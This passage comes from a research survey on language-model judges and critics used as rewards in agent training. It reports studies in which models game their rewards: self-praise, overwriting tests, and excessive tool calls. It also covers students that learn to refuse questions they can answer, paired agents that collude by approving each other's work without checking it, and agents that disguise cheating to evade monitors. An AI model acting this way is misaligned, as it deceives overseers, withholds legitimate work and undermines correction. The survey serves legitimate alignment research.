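Later work confirms the overlap and puts numbers on what a panel of judges is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

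effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many judges of this kind join the panel, the total can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

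Models with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive LLM judges repeated the errors too. Part of this overlap may come from the human labels, because on most of the rating scales the judges were simply harsher than the human raters.

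Lower correlation may not help much, however, according to Gorbett and colleagues. They tested families using probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to tell whether it treats a claim as true. A mass-mean probe compares the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a boundary between them.

| Probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | False agreement |
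|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but false agreement fell by less than a point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. Two families had only one model each, so these less accurate models appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixing families lowered false agreement by 0.9 points with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic ones. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made the two models.

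### What does a student learn from its judge?

The studies above measure mistakes that models already share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tests whether training on a judge's verdicts passes on the judge's mistakes. In 814 training runs, two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". The main judges were near-peers of the students, with 8 to 13 billion parameters and no answer key.

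At their usual settings, these judges accepted so many wrong answers that the students rarely learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the confidence a judge needed before accepting an answer. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers.

Verdicts on single answers had little effect beyond the training questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the student often memorised it, but only for that question. Judges accepted their own student's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones.

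Training on correct verdicts barely helped on new questions either. Yue and Vance compared trained students with an untrained student that sampled 32 answers per question and abstained on the questions where those answers agreed least. At equal abstention rates, students trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points out of 100 below the untrained student, while students trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it. By a separate count, grading with knowledge of the answers corrected only about one in a hundred of the students' answers to new questions. A reward can only reinforce answers the student already gives, and the student has no judge to consult on new questions.

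A judge's attitude to a whole kind of question did transfer. The strict judges doubted answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Yue and Vance tested the students on 270 former states that weren't in the training data. The reward in the table is the students' score on other new questions, recalculated with the true answers; 100 means every answer was right.

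| Grader | Qwen, reward | Llama, reward | Qwen, known capitals refused | Llama, known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, usual setting | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strictest setting | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |
| Majority of five judges, strictest setting | 65.5 | 67.6 | 85% | 95% |
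| Student's own untrained majority | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |

Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 of its samples. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it responded "I don't know", but it still answered 99% of the questions about present-day capitals it could name. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the former-state capitals it had been refusing to name, so the knowledge was still there.

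The judges' strictness explains part of the loss. With an answer key that rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same rate of abstention, Llama refused to name 50% of these capitals and Qwen 19%. The rest of the loss depended on which answers the judges rejected.

### How twelve verdicts decided a category

The training set had 750 questions, and each student correctly answered just twelve about the capitals of former states. Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's verdicts, changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers, and trained new students.

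| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama, known capitals refused | Qwen, known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

In a more lenient version, where the judge accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, rejecting all twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

Under GRPO, a judge's verdict on one answer can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose a student gives the right capital in seven of eight attempts and says "I don't know" in the other, which earns a reward of 0.5. If the judge accepts the capital, the seven attempts each earn 1 and the refusal gets an advantage of −2.65. If the judge rejects it, they each earn 0 and the refusal gets +2.65. What the student learns can carry over to any question that looks similar.

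That last step depends on a pattern the student can recognise. Yue and Vance built graders with different kinds of error and compared their effects on training questions and new ones.

| Grader's error | Share of the effect that carried over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary but fixed set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejecting right answers on a random half of each type of question | 4% |
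| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers on certain types of question | 77–87% |

Students also refused answers that their own judge would have accepted. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62% to 95% of such answers about former-state capitals. Ordinary measurements would miss this because the total refusals were similar. Students of strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students of equally strict random graders, but the judges had concentrated the refusals in certain categories.

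The damage also occurred below the strictest setting. When the Qwen and Mistral judges accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 42% and 38% of the capitals, respectively, although single runs with the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68%. With two other judges at that setting, it refused only 3% and 7%. Beyond former states, students of strict judges also gave up on many questions of the form "In what country is X?". Llama refused 83% of those it had reliably answered before, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections.

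A jury didn't fix the problem because its members tended to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three judges in the comparison also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The five-judge majority was better overall than any single judge at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve crucial answers. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of them, but Yue and Vance didn't train students with it.

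### Rewarding agreement with the untrained student

Training without a judge may be better if the judge's uncertainty transfers to the student but its knowledge hardly does. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, that answer was treated as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Students trained this way, without labels or a judge, scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained on the real answer key.

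The method fails when a student is confidently wrong. On one dataset, Qwen's majority answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. With the agreement threshold at 20, training rewarded many wrong answers, and the student finished 3.4 points below one trained on the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed this, but finding the right threshold requires some labelled questions. Training with better-informed graders still produced higher scores, by 2.0 points with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3.1 with a judge given the correct answers.

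Fixing the votes before training may partly explain why this worked. *Checking the Checkers* describes longer runs in which the model graded itself, often by a majority vote among its current attempts. Large-scale training of this kind eventually collapsed. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. Yue and Vance trained for only 120 steps, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Their method also teaches a student when to answer, without giving it new facts.

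### From single answers to turns

None of these experiments tested critiques of an agent's turns, so applying their results to turn-level critique requires several assumptions. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, Kohli used one-word classifications, and Yue and Vance used short answers with a numerical reward.

The critic's mistakes would have to cluster in kinds of turn that the agent can recognise, such as checking a file or asking the user a question, and they may not. Yue and Vance looked for similar clusters in judges' verdicts on 1,200 harmless open-ended requests and found none, so they had nothing to train on. The agent would also need an alternative that the critic scores higher. In the question-answering task, "I don't know" was always available and always earned 0.5. An agent whose critic marks down file checks could skip them, but an agent whose critic marks down a necessary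 step might have no alternative.

A further assumption is that nothing else corrects the critic. An agent's environment often reveals mistakes that would go unnoticed if a model were judging answers to factual questions. If skipping file checks makes episodes fail, an outcome reward will train the agent to check files again. This protection is weakest when every attempt in a group fails, because what the agent learns then depends only on the critic's feedback.

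The overlap between critic and agent might also be higher than the figures above, since Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model reviews another's work than when both judge fixed claims. Writing out the reasoning may not help. When Kohli had the nine judges reason before answering, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. But a written critique, unlike a bare verdict, gives the agent reasons it can check.

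*Checking the Checkers*, which covers work up to September 2026, found audits of the checkers used for agents but no training studies of how the checkers' errors affect the agents. Developers can still look for blind spots in advance. Yue and Vance recommend giving the judge answers that the untrained model is sure of and counting how many it rejects for each kind of question. For an agent, the equivalent would be to collect turns from successful episodes, sort them by kind, and check whether the critic rejects most turns of any one kind.

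## What happens when agents are trained to please a critic?

Testing a critic on turns the agent already takes can reveal blind spots, but training changes which turns the agent takes. If the critic overrates something the agent almost never does, the flaw is harmless at first. Once the agent does it by chance and scores well, training makes it more common. This is how reward hacking starts, and it can happen without any intent to deceive. The measured reward goes up, but the agent gets no better at the intended task.

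### Why training moves towards the bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

A judge is biased when it consistently overrates or underrates something, whereas noise is random error that averages out over many episodes. Suppose a coach gives the Data Engineer an extra point whenever a turn ends with a confident summary. A 4B model may not be able to write better cleaning code, but it can add a summary, so adding one is the easier way to raise its score.

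In ordinary training, nobody can observe true quality separately from the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, an environment in which they added a known bias to the reward. One judge scores each answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and a second adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words, a certain layout or self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the sum of the two scores and tracked the first judge's score as a stand-in for true quality. In six of eight combinations of task and bias, the sum kept rising while the first judge's score fell or levelled off.

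| Task | Feature the judge overrates | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more common in good answers (above 1) or bad ones (below 1) during the first 60 steps. Hacking mostly began sooner when the ratio was higher, probably because training for quality also made the feature more common. If these six runs are representative, agents may exploit a critic's preference sooner when the preferred feature often accompanies good work.

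Training with the self-praise bias lowered a model's score on HealthBench, a test of health answers, from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with the unbiased judge raised it to 47.4. A second judge may miss such damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model that learned self-praise while training on instructions scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the model trained without the bias.

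Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs, without access to the first judge's separate score. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses what changed, and narrows down when the change began. Its best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of when the change began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed three of the six. Such monitors can miss hacking because a self-praising answer can look normal until most answers are like it.

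### Predicting which flaw gets exploited first

Some judges accept degenerate answers, which make no attempt at the problem. A list of such flaws doesn't tell a developer which one training will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

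With 256 responses per step and invented rates, three patterns might compare like this:

| Pattern | Share of responses | Share wrongly accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common but usually rejected | 4.0% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Less common but often accepted | 1.2% | 70% | 2.2 |
| Rare but almost always accepted | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

The middle pattern leads in neither column but earns the most undeserved rewards, so training should reinforce it first.

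Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 known kinds of degenerate answer on 471 mathematics problems. They also sampled their starting model, which has 1.5 billion weights, and found such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. They therefore added these answers to a short round of fine-tuning, with each kind making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They varied each kind's share across three starting models, so that how often a model produced a kind of answer didn't depend on how often judges accepted it.

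Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs: 24 paired four judges with hard and easy problems, nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no patterns mixed in. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked whether answers were correct, but its results didn't influence training. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that showed it and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

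Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure before training. The first pattern exploited was also the one the judge accepted most often in six of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in two. In another six runs, Lyu and colleagues mixed in only two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was either accepted less often or produced less often than the other. The model exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six.

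A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept certain degenerate answers, which hardly affected its accuracy because ordinary answers rarely take that form.

### Why hard tasks are riskier

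All 12 cases of exploitation were on hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts. None were on easy problems, which it solved five to seven times. The explanation lies in GRPO's comparison within a group. If a judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. When real solutions are rare, a degenerate answer may be the only one in its group to receive any reward. The hard and easy problems came from different sources, which could explain some of the difference.

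A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could earn the reward by overwriting the tests. Every run learned to do this on the hard problems, but only 60% of runs did on an easier set. This is a problem for dense feedback, which can help most on tasks where most attempts fail.

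Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in three of the six runs with two patterns, the other pattern later took over. Lyu and colleagues also used one small model, short mathematics answers and patterns they had planted, so a larger agent might find an exploit nobody had thought to list.

### Does scoring every turn make this worse?

Scoring every turn may make exploitation more likely, because in the exposure formula, more scored outputs mean more chances to reward a mistake. Suppose 0.1% of outputs have a certain flaw and the judge accepts half of them. With one score for each of 256 episodes, the exposure is about 0.13. With a score for each of 20 turns per episode, it is about 2.6, which is above 1.92, the lowest exposure of any pattern that the model exploited in the main runs. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that every added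 reward component gives the model something new to exploit.

This is an inference, as Lyu and colleagues tested only single answers. A mistaken turn score also affects one turn, not the whole episode, and the environment's response may expose the mistake. Even so, checking each step doesn't by itself protect a judge. When *ScalePRM* trained a model on final verdicts alone, the model exploited judges that checked each step after only 50 to 100 training steps, but took about 400 to exploit one that assessed only the outcome.

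The most direct comparison for agents comes from video editing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9B agent to make film trailers, with tasks ranging from choosing shots to adding sound and transitions. The sound and transitions task, Fine Cut, took the untrained agent 87 turns on average. They added a stronger model's score for each turn to the outcome-based advantage, with a weight of 0.5. In a variant, the weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

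| Training | Average score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per episode | Episodes cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and turn scores | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and turn scores, then outcome only | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, turn scores kept rising after update 30 while outcomes got worse. The judge gave higher scores for inspecting the footage and reflecting on the work. Both are useful, but the agent did them so much that it often ran out of budget before delivering anything. Each call could look sensible on its own, so a critic scoring one turn at a time could easily miss the problem.

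Turn scores helped with Fine Cut even at the fixed weight. But a language model supplied the whole outcome score for that task, both in training and in the final test, so some of the gain could come from satisfying that second judge. The experiment also doesn't show whether having more scores caused the gain, because it didn't compare the turn scores with a single score per episode from the same judge that scored the turns.

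### When the critic gains from approval

The problem gets worse if the critic benefits from high scores too. If the Modeler graded the Data Engineer's turns and the two shared the resulting reward, the Modeler could maximize it by giving every turn full marks. Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts instead can also lead to automatic approval.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game from earlier work by Shi and colleagues. In each of ten episodes, two agents each complete a task and then judge the other's work. The rule is to approve only after reading the other agent's complete work log. In the main setting, the logs are too long to send, so the rule allows only rejection. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, earn points if they did, and write private notes to keep for later episodes.

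The agents solve about 87% of their tasks, so approving without evidence earns an average of 8.7 points out of 10, while following the rule against this earns 1.3. Shi and colleagues found that agents came to approve each other's work without the log in 93.6% of ten-episode games across ten models. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although it needs no secret agreement. The agents' weights don't change during the game. Instead, the agents learn from feedback that following the rule earns fewer points, and their notes gradually lead them to stop following it.

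A larger penalty for approving bad work helps only up to a point. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and approving bad work costs an extra λ. If the other agent is right with probability p, automatic approval still pays better than automatic rejection whenever

λ < (4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p).

The extra penalty has to exceed 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95, because checking the other agent's work brings less benefit as that agent becomes more reliable.

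PROVE trains the agents with a reward that depends on evidence. A program checks whether the complete log arrived.

| Evidence | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is now the better choice no matter how reliable the other agent is. With the log, an accurate verdict earns a higher reward than rejecting everything. The method compares each verdict with the same agent's verdicts at the same point in other attempts. It also rewards agents for solving their own tasks, because training them only to review made them worse at those tasks.

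With Qwen3.6-27B, training reduced the share of episodes in which both agents approved without the log from 65.0% to 1.0%, while task success stayed about the same (87.0% before and 86.5% after). When the log could be sent and did arrive, the trained agents approved 92.3% of the time, about as often as before, so they hadn't simply learned to refuse. The effect also held when only one agent was trained. That agent approved without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an agent when neither was trained.

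These results come from one game, with ten held-out sequences of tasks. The method also needs a rule that a program can check, such as "approve only after the tests pass". The program can confirm that a log arrived, but not that the critic understood it. Much of what a critic comments on, such as whether a plan is sensible, produces no comparable record for a program to check.

### Anchors and fixed rules

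One defence is to phase out the critic's turn scores during training, so that only the outcome is rewarded by the end. This gave the best average in the video-editing experiment. The drawback is that the agent loses the critic's help late in training, and someone has to decide when to drop it. Zhao and colleagues chose the phase-out interval after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong.

Another option is to limit how much a judge's opinion can count. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained agents for software and terminal tasks with an outcome reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Checks on each stage of the work, some made by a language model, change this reward by at most 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. A stage in a failed attempt can therefore earn at most −0.8, while a stage in a successful attempt normally earns at least 0.5.

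As in *CriticSearch*, this anchor doesn't hold when every attempt fails. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which scales the small differences between stage scores back up. Because agents could learn to fool the language model that does some of the checking, the method also has fixed rules that detect tricks such as repeating a command to appear active. These rules can only reduce the reward, so an agent can't increase its reward by satisfying them.

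*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives fixed rules more authority. It reports on systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions to raise a judge's score, without changing any weights. In an early version, the rewriting model deleted the judge's whole rubric. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software filled in a default score of 3 out of 5. That score happened to be closer to human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the system adopted the broken version as an improvement.

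In the later design, a failed mechanical check overrides any approval by a language model. Over about 50 rounds, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of them because test results had dropped. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. Such checks are easy to run, but they cover only failures that someone can turn into a rule. Three of the eleven kinds of failure in the paper have no such rule, including a judge that treats a typo as worse than an illegal contract term. The paper is a report from practice and doesn't compare the system with one that lacks the checks.

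### Updating the critic and auditing it first

Updating a critic during training can counter exploits as they appear, as well as keep its advice relevant as the agent improves. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on clinical counselling and creative writing, using rewards from models fitted to human preferences. Every five steps, a language model checked 32 recent outputs for habits that were earning too much reward and could add one penalty. A smaller judge then checked every new output and subtracted 0.5 for each penalty that applied.

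| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with updated penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the fixed reward model, both scores from outside tests fell from their peak even as the reward kept rising. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties prevented most of the decline. Neither retraining the reward model on the discovered habits nor training on longer conversations stopped the hacking by itself.

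Updated penalties require an extra judgment of every output, and the list of penalties tends to grow. They also arrive late, because the model can write a penalty for a habit only after the habit has appeared in several outputs. The judge that applies them is a language model with its own biases.

Auditing a judge before training takes less compute than training with it. In the exposure study, measuring the judges took about 12 GPU hours, compared with about 175 for the main training runs. But fixing a flaw that an audit finds may only delay exploitation. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a model had exploited, the model exploited another one, only 10 or 20 training steps later than before. An audit is more useful for deciding whether to use a judge at all, or for choosing between two.

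### Penalising what a monitor catches

A developer can also use a separate monitor to look for hacking and penalise it. In the programming experiment by Wong and colleagues, most runs with a simple version of this penalty still learned to overwrite the tests, whether the monitor was a language model or a probe of the agent's activations. Agents trained against the language-model monitor learned to make their cheating look legitimate. The share of hacked answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

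Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even at 70% accuracy, these worked at least as well as the real monitors, which were at least that accurate before training. Random mistakes give an agent no pattern to learn. Switching to another judge may not help much, because the tricks that fooled one judge also fooled others. Training against one judge cut its accuracy at spotting hacks by 43%, and three judges not used in training did 30% to 34% worse on the same runs.

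Weak penalties didn't stop the hacking, and strong ones mainly taught agents to evade the monitor. With the strongest penalties, 40% of runs ended up giving almost entirely wrong answers. For probes, discarding flagged attempts worked better than penalising them because it gave agents less information about how to avoid detection. Some agents still learned to hack.

A better design used a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers and easier training problems. In a medical chat task, this made the agent agree with patients' wrong guesses 23 percentage points less often, matching the rate after training without the loophole. In a biography task, it lowered the hacking rate by 86 points by reducing invented facts, while a probe with similar improvements lowered it by only 9. In both tasks, the researchers already knew what kind of cheating to look for.

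## Can AI critics help people oversee work they cannot check?

Supervisors often don't know in advance what to look for. Suppose an agent spends a week designing a drug trial and delivers a 200-page plan. There is no answer key, the trial would take years, and the person who has to approve the plan couldn't have written it. A critique may then be the only detailed signal for that person's decision and for training the agent.

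For oversight, a critic is good if its critiques lead the final judge to accept more sound work and less flawed work. Most of the experiments so far instead measured whether the agent did better after learning from the critic. Researchers can't measure the judge's accuracy on work nobody can check, so they use tasks with known answers, hide the answers from the judge, and choose a judge that is weaker than the agent. The judge is usually a small language model, because people are slow and expensive. People may fall for different tricks than a small model does, so most of the evidence below applies to them only indirectly.

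### From debate to CriticGPT

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed an early version of the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that won. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's main experiment, the judge was a small classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 89% of the time when two debaters with opposing claims took turns choosing them. The debaters were search programs because language models of the time were too weak for the task.

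In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, including their own. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by language models. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, while catching about as many real bugs.

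These models are now several generations old, and later tests of debate gave mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates between people didn't significantly improve human judges' accuracy on questions about a text. Longer debates helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate tended to work best when the judge couldn't see the text. In those cases, debaters may have helped mainly by quoting evidence the judge lacked, which is different from helping a judge evaluate work it can already see.

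### Seeing a flaw and pointing it out

A model can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without producing a useful objection to it. Saunders and colleagues compared these two abilities by asking a model whether an answer was flawed and asking it to write down a flaw that a person could confirm. The results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not, or did not, put into their critiques.

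How specific a critic is matters more when the supervisor can't check the work alone. Suppose a critic assigns a 90% probability to a drug trial being flawed but writes only that the design "raises some concerns". The supervisor has to take its word or ignore it, but could check the relevant page if the critic wrote that the final analysis leaves out patients who dropped out.

Some of this gap comes from a lack of skill, which training may fix. But training may also fail to reward a critic for reporting what it detects, for example if the reward depends on the agent's success or on a judge that penalizes objections. A critic that states the flaw clearly still has to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true labels and found that it could learn to convince the judge, but only slowly. They suspect this was because the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard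 to change.

### When does a critique help a weaker judge?

Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer then defends it and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. The debate version adds a critic, which is a second copy of the strong model and therefore the proposer's peer. The critic reads the solution, decides whether to agree with it, and argues for its view.

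The judge's score is macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by giving the same verdict every time. For each class of answer (correct and incorrect), the F1 score is

2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

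The table shows how much the critic improved this score. The last two columns show how often the judge did real checking of its own before reaching a correct verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
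| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique. People often argue for AI critics on the grounds that models are better at verifying solutions than at producing them. All five strong models had this advantage, so it didn't predict where critics would help.

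*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's write-up of the same experiments, gives an example of a useful objection from a programming problem. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure, with n points and subtree sizes that add up to s. The proposer's program treated the request as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the problem's sample cases and accepted the program. The critic supplied the correct minimum and a case where the program failed, n = 3 and s = 3, since the total for three points can't be below 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

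On one problem where debate failed, the critic correctly pointed out that the program gave the wrong answer for n = 0. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, writing in a table of checks that the program handled n = 0 separately, although the code contained no such line. A person in a hurry could make the same mistake.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing all later rounds left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. To label answers, a supervisor could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the later rounds, which would take much less compute.

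Debate helped mostly by reducing the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. The rate at which they rejected correct ones stayed about the same. Reducing false acceptances is more valuable than reducing false rejections if the verdicts will serve as rewards, because rewarding wrong answers can train a model to produce more of them.

Five pairings are too few to establish why debate helps. The three that benefited were also the most capable, and the critic's advantage and the judge's diligence were always both present or both absent, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The first gain in the table also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, because the original prompt had made the consultancy judge too harsh.

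Code suits this method because a single failing input proves that a program is wrong. Mathematics suited it less well when only the final answer counted. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the last few months. A critic can refute such a step without showing that the answer is wrong. Research is harder still. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate gave a judge little or no help in spotting deliberately sabotaged AI safety research.

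### Choosing answers that win debates

The proposers in those experiments were not trained against the judge. Once the goal is to win the judge's approval, answers may become persuasive faster than they become accurate. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this by selecting answers instead of retraining a model. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the solutions, critiques and rebuttals, and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge.

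Selection works by drawing n solutions at random and keeping the one the judge likes best. If the judge ranks N solutions from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of ending up with the solution ranked r is

(r ÷ N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, a single random draw is the judge's top-rated solution 2% of the time. Ten draws include it 18% of the time, and include at least one of the judge's top five 65% of the time. Drawing more solutions therefore acts a little like training for longer against the same judge.

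The critic can be selected in the same way, by keeping the critique that most lowers the judge's score. With invented scores, two solutions might compare like this:

| Solution | Judge's score alone | Score after the strongest critique |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but terse | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Wrong but confident | 0.85 | 0.30 |

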